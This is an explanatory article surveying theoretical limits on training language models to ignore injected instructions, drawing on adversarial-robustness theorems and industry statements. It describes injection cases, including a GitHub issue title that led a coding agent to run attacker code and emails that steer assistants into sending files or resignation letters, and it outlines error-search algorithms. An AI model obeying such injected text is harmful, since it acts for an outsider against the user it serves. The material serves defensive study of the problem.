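# Are there theoretical limits on training language models to ignore injected instructions?

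## What prompt injection is and what a limit would mean

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The attacker puts instructions into text that the model is only supposed to read, such as an email, a web page or a file, and the model acts for the attacker instead of its user. The name dates from 2022. Developers have since given models tools to send email, browse the web and run code, so an injection can now do more damage than a bad answer. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which an attacker filed an issue with a crafted title on the code-hosting site GitHub, and a coding agent read the title and ran the attacker's code.

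Developers train models to ignore such instructions, but attackers keep finding ones that work. This could be a temporary engineering problem, or it could be mathematically unavoidable. "Prompt injection cannot be prevented" can mean several quite different things, with different implications for what more training would achieve.

### One sequence of tokens

A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses that sequence to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software around the model picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Anything that is to influence the output has to be in that sequence, including the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and any documents the request concerns.

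Suppose an email assistant can fetch and send mail, and the user asks it only to summarise the unread messages. The software fetches ten messages and pastes them in after the request. Nine are ordinary, but the tenth tells the assistant to forward the user's tax documents to an outside address. It comes from a stranger who has the user's email address but not their password. The assistant should only write the summary. However, the model can also use the send tool by producing tokens in a format that the surrounding software recognises and executes. If the stranger's text makes those tokens likely enough that the model produces them, the software sends the documents.

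OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about the agent in the company's Atlas browser, includes a hypothetical very similar to this one. It also describes an attack found by OpenAI's own automated attacker, which planted a message in an inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive.

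Developers mark the parts of the sequence with role tags, which are special tokens that show where the developer's text, the user's text or an outside document begins. A library function assembles the messages and inserts the tags. Chen and colleagues assume that it does so properly, so that an outsider can type something that resembles a tag but can't create a real one. Under this assumption, the model always receives correct information about which text came from where.

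How the model uses that information depends on its training. The tag is one more token in the model's input, and nothing outside the model enforces it. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) measured how models internally represent who is speaking. It found that tags and writing style feed into much the same internal features, and that style dominates when the two conflict.

### Injection and jailbreaking

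In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker is an outsider. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. They demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems, and described how it could be delivered through pages that a search retrieves, emails, or text that a user copies from a hostile site and pastes in. They also noted that an assistant that both reads and sends email could pass an injection on to the next inbox, as a computer worm does.

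In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to produce something its developer has forbidden. The victim is the developer or a third party, whereas the victim of a prompt injection is usually the user.

The defender's problem also differs. In a jailbreak, the hostile text is in the user's part of the input, where the model is supposed to follow instructions, so the model has to weigh the request against the developer's rules. In the email case, the model doesn't have to make that judgement. The stranger's text is in the data, and when the user has asked only for a summary, the model should not follow any instructions there, however reasonable they sound. A proof that no model can separate harmful requests from harmless ones would therefore not settle whether a model can ignore instructions in one marked part of its input. Many of the impossibility proofs for language models concern jailbreaks,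 and each needs to be checked before it is applied to injection.

Definitions of prompt injection differ. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit whose lists of top risks many security teams work from, counts jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection and uses "direct" injection for input from the user. Chen and colleagues exclude attacks by the user. They also exclude two difficult cases in which the attacker is an outsider. In one, the agent must work out for itself which text to trust. In the other, it should follow instructions in the data if they fit what the user wanted. Both are common in real offices. For example, an assistant told to "deal with whatever my accountant needs" has to take some instructions from email.

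### Adversarial examples

Much of the relevant theory predates language models and comes from work on image classifiers, programs that take a photograph and return a label. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered on purpose, usually slightly, so that the model gets it wrong. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, write the quantity that a robust classifier should keep small as

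$$\mathbb{P}_{X \sim D}\big(\exists\, z:\ \|z\| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ and } \ h(X+z) \ne f(X+z)\big).$$

Here X is a photograph drawn at random from the distribution D, f gives the true label, h gives the classifier's label, and z is the attacker's change. The number ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the theorem or test allows. When ε is zero, the formula gives the ordinary error rate.

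Very small changes to an input can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy. When Bubeck and colleagues wrote, the best ordinary classifiers correctly labelled more than 95% of the photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. The best defended classifier fell below 50% once an attacker could shift each pixel value by an amount on the order of 0.01. For most photographs, an attacker can choose a change that a person cannot see but that alters the label.

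Injection fits this picture loosely. The stranger's message is a change to the input, and the forwarded documents are the error. But the stranger wrote a whole message, of any length they liked and in plain English the user could read, rather than changing an existing inbox by some small ε. Theorems that assume a small ε, or a particular way of measuring distance between images, must be adapted before they apply to email.

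### Why every limit needs a utility condition

Write s for the trusted instructions, d for the clean data, d′ for the same data with an injection added, and f for the model. Injection invariance is the property that

$$f(s, d') = f(s, d)$$

for every injection. Since a language model's output is random, the equals sign relates two probability distributions over outputs, which is how Chen and colleagues state it.

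Injection-invariance is stricter than safety in the everyday sense. If the assistant leaves the tax documents alone but adds a line to its summary warning that one message tried to give it orders, most users would be pleased. The assistant is still not injection-invariant, because it would not have written that line without the injection. Chen and colleagues, like most of the field, use a looser test and count an attack as successful only if the model completes the injected task. A correct proof that perfect invariance is impossible would therefore not rule out a model that never forwards anything an injection tells it to.

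A model can also satisfy the equation trivially by ignoring the data, so that f(s, d) = g(s) for some function g of the instructions alone. Both sides then equal g(s), whatever the inbox holds. In the running example, an assistant that answers every request for a summary with the same stock sentence would be useless, even though no email could influence it.

So no theorem can rule out injection invariance by itself. A real limit has to show that invariance clashes with utility, meaning the model's legitimate work, including work that depends on what the data say. Chen and colleagues make utility a separate requirement. On clean data their ideal model behaves exactly as the undefended model f₀ does, f(s, d) = f₀(s, d), and putting the two requirements together gives

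$$f(s, d') = f_0(s, d).$$

During training, a developer can compute the right-hand side because they made d′ by adding an injection to a known d. In use, the model receives only d′ and has to respond as though the injection had been removed. If the same inbox could be clean on one day and injected on another, with different correct responses, the equation would require two outputs for one input, and no function could satisfy it. Whether that happens depends on the task. For an assistant that only summarises, the developer can specify that no email authorises sending anything, which removes the conflict over sending mail.

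### Four kinds of limit

Bubeck and colleagues asked why every classifier then known was vulnerable, and set out four mutually exclusive explanations: no robust classifier exists; one exists, but finding it takes too much training data; the data suffice, but the computation is intractable; or "we just have not found the right algorithm yet". The fourth is not a limit, and it remains the alternative explanation for any run of broken defences, however long. For security purposes, a limit on certification should replace it in the list.

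If no correct rule exists, no amount of training examples or computing power will produce an assistant that meets the requirement. The developer has to change the task instead, for instance by removing the send tool or giving the model better information about where each text came from.

With a shortage of data, by contrast, a correct rule would exist and each new batch of attacks in the training set would bring the assistant closer to it, but reaching it would take more examples than anyone could collect. Bubeck and colleagues give evidence against this explanation for classifiers. They prove that for a broad set of tasks, if a robust classifier exists, relatively few examples are enough to identify it, though doing so may take exponential time.

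Computational limits come in two versions. In the first, the correct rule is too slow to run. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) gives examples of classification tasks that have fast classifiers and robust classifiers, but none that is both. In the second, the rule runs quickly once found, but finding it is hard. Bubeck and colleagues construct a task that is easy to learn in the ordinary way, but that no efficient algorithm working from statistical averages over the data can learn robustly. Such algorithms include the gradient methods used to train neural networks. Both results concern tasks that the researchers built for the purpose, so they show that such limits can occur, but not that email is such a task.

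A limit on certification is a separate matter, because the assistant may already be secure but nobody can show it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible emails of a thousand tokens. Testing covers essentially none of them, so any claim stronger than "it survived these attacks" would require a proof about the model itself. An organisation deciding whether to connect the assistant to its payroll might find this limit as discouraging as the first, though it makes no difference to a user whose documents stay where they are.

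### The official statements

The most often quoted statement comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published on 8 December 2025. It compares prompt injection with an older attack on databases. Websites used to paste visitors' text straight into commands in the database language SQL, so a visitor could type text that the database then executed. Parameterised queries ended this for sites that adopted them, because the command and the visitor's text are sent separately and the database engine can never interpret the text as a command. David C argues that language models have no such division because they only ever predict the next token.

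His conclusion is more cautious than many retellings of it. He calls it "very possible" that no defence will ever end prompt injection as completely as parameterised queries end SQL injection, and in his summary he says there is "a good chance" of this. In one place he goes further and says he would argue that models are "inherently confusable" and that no mitigation can eliminate the risk. The post contains no proof of either claim.

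The premise about tokens does not by itself support the strong conclusion, because an assistant that ignores its data also predicts the next token from a single sequence, and it is immune to injection. Using a single sequence does remove the guarantee that a database engine provides by construction. David C's point is much harder to dispute if it is read as a claim about guarantees, as the comparison with SQL suggests.

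OpenAI expressed a similar view two weeks later, on 22 December 2025. It predicted that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". On certification, it wrote that the nature of prompt injection makes deterministic security guarantees "challenging". In the same post, OpenAI announced a newly trained version of the agent and said it expected the risk to keep falling.

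In its 2025 list, OWASP called it "unclear" whether foolproof methods of preventing prompt injection exist. Its wording is firmer in the 2026 list, dated 3 August, where it tells developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and adds that the model will be fooled (quoted in Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, 2026). According to Respan (2026), a company that sells testing tools, the injection entry repeats the NCSC's observation that there is no clean equivalent of a parameterised query. Prompt injection ranks first mainly because of a practitioner vote, which carries three-quarters of the weight. Ranked by recorded incidents alone, it would have dropped out of the top ten, which OWASP attributes to how hard teams work to prevent it. Neither the vote nor the incident count shows whether prevention is possible. The advice to build safeguards around the model is sound engineering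 under any of the four kinds of limit, and also if there is no limit and the right training method just hasn't been found.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from Google, Nvidia and several universities, conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. It bases this on the record of past defences, first in computer vision and then in language models. *SecOPD* (2026), which presents a training method, disputes the view that "you cannot rely on the model to be secure", citing its own results, in which the strongest attack tested succeeded an order of magnitude less often. Both papers could be right, because the attack still sometimes succeeded and the conjecture is about attackers who keep trying.

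## Proofs that every input lies close to an error

In 2018 several groups of researchers offered a geometric explanation of why defences for image classifiers kept failing. In a space with many dimensions, any set of inputs that is not vanishingly small lies close to nearly every other input, an effect mathematicians call concentration of measure. If that set is the error set (all the inputs on which a model behaves wrongly), then almost every input is close to an error, regardless of the model's design or training. If the effect applied to text, training could make errors rarer but could hardly move them out of an attacker's reach.

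### Why a small error set is close to everything

On an ordinary globe, a polar cap that covers 1% of the surface is far from most places. On a sphere in 500 dimensions, nearly all of the surface lies within a few degrees of the equator, whichever point one picks as the pole, so a cap covering 1% has to stretch to about six degrees from the equator. A random point is therefore usually close to the cap. The same is true of any other shape that covers 1%, because a classical theorem shows that, among sets of a given size, a cap stays furthest from the rest of the sphere on average.

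Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, a paper also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, applied this to a toy task: decide whether a point lies on a sphere of radius 1 or on a larger one of radius 1.3. Write μ(E) for the share of the inner sphere that a classifier gets wrong, and d(E) for the average distance from a random point to the nearest error. For any classifier whatever, d(E) is at most about

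$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu(E))}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With n = 500, an error rate of 1% puts the average error at most about 0.10 away. An error rate of one in ten million raises that only to about 0.23.

They then trained a neural network on 50 million points in 500 dimensions. It made no mistakes on 20 million test points, but a search that followed the network's gradients along the inner sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. For comparison, among 10,000 random points on that sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart.

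The paper also describes an exception, a second network whose formula suited the task. It reached a perfect solution when it trained on unlimited fresh data, so it had no errors and therefore no adversarial examples. When the same network trained on only a million points, it again passed a test on 20 million points, but 325 of its 500 coefficients lay outside the range that a perfect solution allows, so some errors existed. The researchers estimated its error rate at about 10⁻²⁰.

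Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, showed that the argument also holds for spaces other than spheres. For any space of inputs with a probability distribution and a distance, α(b) is the largest share of inputs that can lie further than b from a set containing at least half of them. The space is concentrated if α(b) falls quickly as b grows.

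Suppose a model's error rate is greater than α(b). If no more than half of all inputs lay within b of an error, the remaining inputs would make up at least half the space, so all but a share α(b) of the space would lie within b of them. Because the error set is larger than α(b), at least one error would then lie within b of a remaining input, which contradicts the definition of those inputs. More than half the space must therefore lie within b of an error, and all but a share α(b₂) must lie within b + b₂ of one.

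The only property of the model that the proof uses is its error rate. An "error" can also be any bad event, such as an email assistant sending a file nobody asked it to send.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a version that covers classifiers with no errors at all. They treat an image with n pixel values as a point in an n-dimensional cube, and they consider a class, such as "cat", to which the classifier assigns no more than half of the cube. A random cat picture is then either misclassified or within distance ε of a point with a different label, with probability at least

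$$1 - U_c\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

U_c is the highest density that the cat pictures reach anywhere in the cube. It equals 1 if they are spread evenly and grows as they bunch together. (The exponent is the one given by Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, who correct a misprint in the original.)

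A perfect classifier can have adversarial examples under Shafahi and colleagues' definition because they compare the label of the altered picture with the label of the original. If the two labels differ and both are correct, the alteration has turned a cat, for example, into something else. Mahloujifar and colleagues avoid this problem by judging the model's answer against the correct answer for the altered input, but their theorem then needs a model that already makes some errors.

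### The argument for strings of tokens

Text is not exempt from these results merely because a word can't be changed by 1% of its value. The natural distance between two strings of n tokens is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which they differ. If each token is drawn independently, strings under this distance form a concentrated space, whatever the vocabulary and the probabilities at each position.

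The proof takes a few lines. Let E be an error set with probability e, and let f(x) be the Hamming distance from a string x to the nearest member of E. Changing one token of x changes f(x) by at most 1. McDiarmid's inequality applies to any such function of independent variables. It limits how often f can stray from its average value a:

$$\Pr[f \le a-b] \le e^{-2b^2/n}, \qquad \Pr[f \ge a+b] \le e^{-2b^2/n}.$$

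(The e on the right-hand sides is the base of natural logarithms, not the error rate.) Strings in E have f = 0. Setting b = a in the first inequality therefore shows that the error rate is at most exp(−2a²/n), which rearranges to

$$a \le \sqrt{\tfrac{n}{2}\ln\tfrac{1}{e}}.$$

Mahloujifar and colleagues prove this half in their paper. For the other half, choose b so that the right-hand side of the second inequality equals a small fraction d, which gives b = √((n/2) ln(1/d)). Adding the two, all but a fraction d of strings lie within

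$$t = \sqrt{\tfrac{n}{2}}\left(\sqrt{\ln\tfrac{1}{e}}+\sqrt{\ln\tfrac{1}{d}}\right)$$

edits of an error.

For example, if a model errs on one in a thousand emails of 1,000 tokens, then n = 1000 and e = 0.001. Setting d = 0.01 gives a bound for 99% of emails. The average distance to an error is at most 59 edits and the second term adds 48, so 99% of these emails are within about 107 edits of an error. Michel Talagrand's inequality gives almost exactly the same figure. The bounds for other lengths and error rates, again for 99% of strings, are as follows.

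| Length in tokens | Edits if e = 0.001 | Edits if e = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34 | 47 |
| 1,000 | 107 | 150 |
| 10,000 | 338 | 474 |

The number of edits needed to reach an error grows with the square root of the text's length, so a smaller fraction of a longer text has to change. Making errors a million times rarer increases the distance to the nearest error by only about 40%. If training worked on this kind of text and only reduced the error rate, it would give very little protection against an attacker who can make a fixed number of edits.

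The bound becomes trivial at extremely low error rates. Any two strings of 1,000 tokens are within 1,000 edits of each other, and t reaches 1,000 when the error rate falls to about 10⁻⁷⁸⁷. If all 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible strings were equally likely, an error set could contain about 10⁴²¹³ of them and still be too small for the theorem to restrict where they are.

### Which premises hold for language

Real text badly violates the premise that tokens are independent. Dependence between tokens can destroy concentration altogether. For example, if a source produces only two strings, one made entirely of the token "yes" and the other entirely of "no", the two are as far apart as possible, and a model could get one wrong without any error near the other.

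English is less extreme, but it fills only a tiny part of the space of strings. Shafahi and colleagues prove a version of their theorem for attackers who change few pixels, with the guarantee 1 − 2U_c exp(−t²/n). The same algebra works for tokens if U_c is the ratio of the most likely email's probability to that of a uniformly random string. Since t cannot exceed n, the guarantee is vacuous unless U_c is below about half of exp(n). With a vocabulary of 100,000, this would require roughly 37,000 equally plausible tokens at every position. Comparing with random strings that have realistic word frequencies would lower this number, but most of the vocabulary is still implausible after "the meeting is on".

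Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated how much of the space of possible images each class of photographs occupies, and found that the share shrinks at least exponentially as resolution rises. For their smallest pictures of vegetable seeds, 32 pixels on a side, the formula from Shafahi and colleagues would not guarantee that an attack exists until the attacker could change pixels by about half their full range. Real attacks succeed with changes of around 1% or less.

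The attacks nevertheless got easier as resolution rose. The team had trained a ResNet-50 image classifier on attacks, and the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90% of the seed pictures fell more than fivefold as the pictures grew from 64 to 400 pixels on a side. The team leaves open whether the cause is the architecture of neural networks or geometry combined with the distribution of real images. So a classifier may well be vulnerable even when a false premise invalidates the proof that it is.

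Conversely, real data can leave more room than the theorems suggest. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed an artificial error set that covered 1% of the images at an average distance of 6.59. An ordinary trained network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. Better training could in principle push errors about five times further away without making them any rarer. (Whether robustness has to cost accuracy is a separate question with its own theorems.)

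A small distance between two images is a fair sign that they look the same to a person, but distance is a poor measure of whether two texts mean the same thing. Deleting "not" is a single edit that can reverse an instruction, and a faithful paraphrase may share almost no tokens with the original. Changing 107 tokens in 1,000 is a substantial rewrite that any reader would notice.

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, also observe that any change to a prompt is perceptible, and their theorem on jailbreaks measures distances between outputs instead of between texts. They treat the model's probabilities over possible answers as a point in a geometric space, mark off a harmful zone, and let the attacker move the point by at most ε through rewording. The attacker probably reaches the harmful zone unless training has concentrated the model's possible outputs deep inside the safe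 one. The theorem assumes that rewording can move the output that far, and that harmful answers keep some probability after training. With injection, the dispute is over how far a stranger's text can move the output, and for an injection-invariant model that distance is zero. Su and colleagues used their theorem to design a training change that cut the average success rate of jailbreaks on HarmBench, a standard test, from 42% to 37%.

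**The proofs assume that the edits don't change the correct answer.** This is doubtful for most language tasks, since rewriting a tenth of an email usually changes what counts as a good summary of it. The assumption holds better for injection than for images, though, because an assistant asked only for a summary should not send the tax documents, whatever the inbox contains. The theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues can therefore use "the assistant sends something" as its bad event, since sending remains wrong after any edit to the inbox.

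The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues fits this case less well, because it applies to a label that covers no more than half of the space. Here the two labels are "sends" and "does not send", and a good assistant gives the second one to every inbox, so the theorem does not apply to such an assistant.

**An error rate above zero.** The proof by Mahloujifar and colleagues requires an error set with noticeable probability under the distribution of ordinary inputs. Language models certainly make mistakes on ordinary email, perhaps at a rate well above one in a thousand, but most of these mistakes are of no use to an attacker. A wrong date in a summary is an error, but the stranger wants the tax documents sent to one particular address, and an assistant may almost never do that without an injected instruction. The e in the formula should be the rate of that specific act, which could be zero, or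 could be too small to measure by sampling, such as 10⁻²⁰.

For image classifiers, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that causing one particular wrong label takes only modestly larger changes to the image than causing any wrong label, and that the gap narrows as resolution rises. A classifier must label every picture, and each of its labels is correct for many pictures, but a specific harmful action by an assistant may not be the right response to any email.

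### An attacker who writes the whole message

All of these theorems describe an attacker who is given somebody else's input and may change it only slightly. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) criticises defence research for adopting this rule without tying it to a real threat. The paper sorts attackers by how much freedom they have. The most restricted must make changes that no person could detect. Someone streaming a pirated boxing match past an automated copyright filter has more freedom, because viewers will tolerate odd cropping as long as they can follow the fight. Others may submit any input that looks genuine or contains some required content, and the least restricted may submit anything.

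One of their examples is close to prompt injection. An attacker plays a recording that makes a voice assistant unlock a house or buy something. The recording needs to sound innocent only if someone is in the room.

The stranger who emails the assistant has about as much freedom, because there is no original message to stay close to. If the user might read the email first, it has to look plausible, but that doesn't limit its distance from any other message. However, the stranger controls only the tenth email, whereas the attacker in the theorems can make the 107 edits anywhere in the string, including the user's request and the nine emails from other people.

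The difference is easy to state formally. An attacker with a perturbation budget b succeeds on an input x if

$$\text{some } x' \text{ within distance } b \text{ of } x \text{ lies in } E.$$

For the stranger, the user's request s and the rest of the inbox d are fixed. Let R(s, d) be the set of messages that would make the assistant misbehave if they arrived in that inbox, which is the part of the error set the stranger can reach. If R(s, d) is empty, the stranger fails regardless of budget. If it contains even one message, a stranger who finds that message succeeds, whether it resembles an ordinary email or gibberish.

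The concentration theorems assume that the set of errors is sizeable and conclude that inputs lie close to an error. That conclusion doesn't help someone injecting instructions, who can use an error at any distance from the original input. The existence of errors does matter to this attacker, but the theorems assume it without proving it.

These geometric theorems allow for the possibility that training could make the reachable set empty. An assistant that ignores its data already has an empty reachable set, but it is useless. The theorems don't account for usefulness, so they leave open whether a useful assistant could also have an empty reachable set.

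A network could be surjective, meaning that every possible output has some input that produces it, and still resist injected instructions. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) studies when the building blocks of modern networks are surjective. Chaining surjective blocks together gives a surjective network, but the input that produces a given output may be a request from the user. For example, an assistant that can send mail should send the tax documents when the user asks it to. Security requires only that changing the stranger's message alone never turns a harmless input into one that makes the assistant send them, and a surjective model could meet that requirement. Not every network is surjective, since some settings of the weights make a block output only zeros.

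### How hard the errors are to find

Most of the concentration proofs show that a nearby error exists but give no method for finding it, and an attacker has to find a message that works. Shafahi and colleagues list the computational difficulty of finding one among the reasons a system might resist attack in practice despite their theorems.

*Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) gives an algorithm for turning an input into a nearby error. The algorithm must be able to draw random inputs and test whether a given input is an error. For a language model, the test could consist of running the model and observing its behavior. The algorithm goes through the string one token at a time. At each position, it samples random endings to estimate the probability that the finished string will be an error. If some other token would raise that probability by more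 than a set factor, or the current token would lower it by more than that factor, the algorithm substitutes the token that makes an error most likely. Otherwise it keeps the current token. The probability starts at e and, with few exceptions, reaches 1 by the last token, after a number of changes proportional to √(n ln(1/(e·d))). The running time is polynomial in n, 1/e and 1/d.

The method also works for text whose tokens depend on one another, if everything after a changed token is resampled to fit it. The resulting email may then have little in common with the original, so it would not count as a small perturbation, but this would not matter to the stranger.

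The stranger hardly needs this algorithm, though. If ordinary messages trigger the bad behaviour at a rate e, then sending 1/e of them (a thousand when e = 0.001) will produce one success on average. The algorithm's advantage is that it finds an error close to a given starting point. Etesami and colleagues also prove that some simpler methods can need exponentially many queries to do this, including searches that fix all their queries in advance and searches that test only inputs near the starting point. Neither result protects an assistant from someone who can write anything and adapt to its replies.

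When e is tiny, both approaches become hopeless, since each takes time that grows with 1/e. But a model with a very low failure rate may still be vulnerable in practice, as the two-spheres experiment shows. The first network in that experiment made no errors on 20 million random points, so random sampling would have been a very slow way to attack it. A gradient search limited to a thousand steps from each starting point still found errors. The search used information about the network that random sampling ignores, and none of the concentration theorems sets a lower limit on how much work such a search must do.

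## Whether robustness must cost accuracy or data

Unlike the geometric theorems, another group of results, mostly from 2018 to 2020, takes usefulness into account. Some prove that a classifier has to give up accuracy on ordinary inputs to become robust, and others that it needs more training data or computing time. Most assume a simple artificial source of data, so how far they apply to injection depends on how closely an assistant's task resembles that source.

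### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that accuracy and robustness conflict in the following task. A classifier must guess a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. It sees one reliable feature, x₁, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. It also sees k weak features, each consisting of random noise with a standard deviation of 1 plus a small shift of size η towards the correct label. A single weak feature is almost useless, but averaging all k reduces the noise's standard deviation to 1/√k. If η is at least 3/√k, the sign of the average matches the correct label more than 99% of the time. With p = 0.95, the weak features together therefore predict y better than the reliable one does.

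The attacker may change each feature by up to 2η. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, that is 0.06, which is far too little to turn x₁ from +1 into −1 but enough to reverse every weak feature's correlation with the label. Together, the weak features then look exactly as they would for the opposite label.

In the proof, let a be the probability that the classifier predicts the label indicated by x₁ when the weak features indicate the other label, and let b be the probability that it predicts the opposite label when x₁ and the weak features indicate the same one. The classifier can't distinguish disagreements caused by an attacker from those that occur naturally, so a and b are the same with and without an attack.

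On clean data the weak features always lean the right way. They disagree with x₁ only when x₁ is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − p, and siding with x₁ is then a mistake. The ordinary error rate is therefore

$$\delta = (1-p)\,a + p\,b.$$

Under attack the weak features always lean the wrong way. They disagree with x₁ when x₁ is right, which happens with probability p, and siding with x₁ is now correct. The share of attacked inputs that the classifier gets right, its robust accuracy, is p·a + (1 − p)·b. Multiplying δ by p/(1 − p) gives p·a + p²b/(1 − p), which is at least as large because p is at least one half. Hence

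$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \delta\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With p = 0.95, the factor is 19. A classifier that is 99% accurate on clean data gets at most 19% of attacked inputs right, and one that is 96% accurate gets at most 76%. A classifier that uses x₁ alone is 95% accurate on both clean and attacked inputs. More data would not help, because the bound applies to every possible classifier.

The training method still determines which of these classifiers a developer gets. For one standard type of linear classifier, Tsipras and colleagues prove that ordinary training produces more than 99% accuracy on clean data and less than 1% under attack. Adversarial training gives the weak features no weight, and its accuracy is p both on clean data and under attack. Their experiments with real images showed a similar tradeoff. On CIFAR-10, training against pixel changes of up to 8/255 raised accuracy under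 attack from 0% to 42% but lowered clean accuracy from 92% to 80%.

### The role tag as the reliable feature

For injection, y can stand for whether the user or an outsider wrote a passage. The role tag is the reliable feature because outsiders can't change it. Wording and format are the weak features. User requests usually sound like requests and most documents don't, but an outsider can write in any style. This mapping is an analogy, not a published theorem about language models.

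If the surrounding software always inserts the tags correctly, p equals 1. The bound becomes meaningless well before p reaches 1, since it exceeds 100% whenever δ is greater than (1 − p)/p. If one tag in 10,000 were wrong, the theorem would restrict only assistants that make fewer than about one error in 10,000. A rule that uses only the tag is right with probability p, with or without an attack. So the theorem implies no trade-off when the tag alone determines whom to obey, as it does for the email assistant asked only for a summary.

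A trained model may still fail to use the tag. If tag and style both predict the author perfectly in the training data, ordinary training does not favor the tag over style. The measurements in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* fit this account. The researchers trained a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal state) on identical texts with different tags, then applied it to a conversation about gardening. With correct tags, the probe assigned the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The average was 83% with no tags and 85% with the whole conversation tagged as the user's.

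*The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) found that models trained to tell roles apart learn to rely on two other weak features, the type of task and closeness to the start of the text. Making the two roles differ more clearly in their tokens' position numbers improved separation substantially. On this reading, training that breaks the link between style and role should reduce injection with little loss of accuracy, as long as the tag identifies the role.

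The trade-off can return when the task needs evidence from the data. Take the assistant that should do whatever the user's accountant needs. Genuine and forged requests both arrive as data, so the tag doesn't distinguish them. Suppose the sender's address gives the right answer 95% of the time, since the accountant sometimes writes from another account and forgers sometimes take over the usual one. The assistant could do better by also considering the tone, the letterhead and any mention of last month's invoice. A forger who can imitate these other cues can alter only their own emails, but the same algebra applies. An assistant that wrongly refuses 1% of genuine requests can refuse at most 19% of well-imitated forgeries. If it goes by the address alone, it refuses 95% of forgeries but also 5% of genuine requests. The developer can escape the bound by using a more reliable signal than the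 address, such as a verified signature or a phone call to the accountant.

Security researchers have run into the same difficulty. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) calls noninterference, a standard security requirement, too strong. It would stop untrusted content from having any effect on what an agent does, but a useful agent has to let such content influence it. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes attacks that plant false data rather than instructions. Strict tracking of where data came from stopped these attacks, but the agent then completed far fewer of its ordinary tasks. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) has a separate theorem for the extreme case, in which a genuine request and a forgery look identical to the assistant.

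### Classes that lie far apart

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied to Tsipras and colleagues that real image collections lack the class overlap that causes the trade-off in the artificial task. The classes in that task overlap because the reliable feature is sometimes wrong and noise can give a weak feature any value. Yang and colleagues call classes r-separated if any two examples with different labels are at least 2r apart. A classifier can then choose whichever class has the nearest member. If an attacker moves an input by less than r, it is still within r of its own class and more than r from every other, so the classifier makes no mistakes.

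They measured the separation in four image collections. The closest two CIFAR-10 training images with different labels differ by 0.212 in at least one pixel value, whereas published attacks typically change pixels by at most 0.031. The smallest gap was in a collection of house numbers, at about three times the usual attack size after the team excluded three duplicate or very noisy images out of 73,257.

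An accurate and robust classifier should therefore exist for these pictures, but the one in the proof isn't practical, because it compares the input with every possible member of each class and a developer has only a sample. When Yang and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, the most robust method gained robustness but lost accuracy on clean images. Ordinary training gave 94% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack, while the most robust method gave 84% and 49%.

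The team attributes this to training methods. One network trained on attacks resisted them on about 93% of its training images but only 44% of new ones. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, raised the most robust network's score under attack from 48.6% to 52.3% without reducing its clean accuracy. That score is still far below that of the perfect classifier in the theorem.

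Classes of text aren't well separated if distance means the number of changed words. Role tags, however, separate passages by who wrote them. An outsider can't turn a passage tagged as data into one tagged as the user's, however many edits they make, so for this attacker the two classes are infinitely far apart. Genuine and forged requests from the accountant may still be identical, with zero distance between them.

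### Ignoring too much

A model can also fail to change its answer when it should. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that turns a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. Models trained to tolerate such changes still answer 3.

The difficulty comes from using a measure of distance that doesn't match meaning. If the developer trains with a budget larger than the smallest meaningful change, the model learns to ignore changes that matter. With a smaller budget, some larger but harmless changes can still fool it. A distance that matched human judgement perfectly would solve this, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that building one is as hard as the classification task, because anyone who had it could label every input by finding the nearest labelled example.

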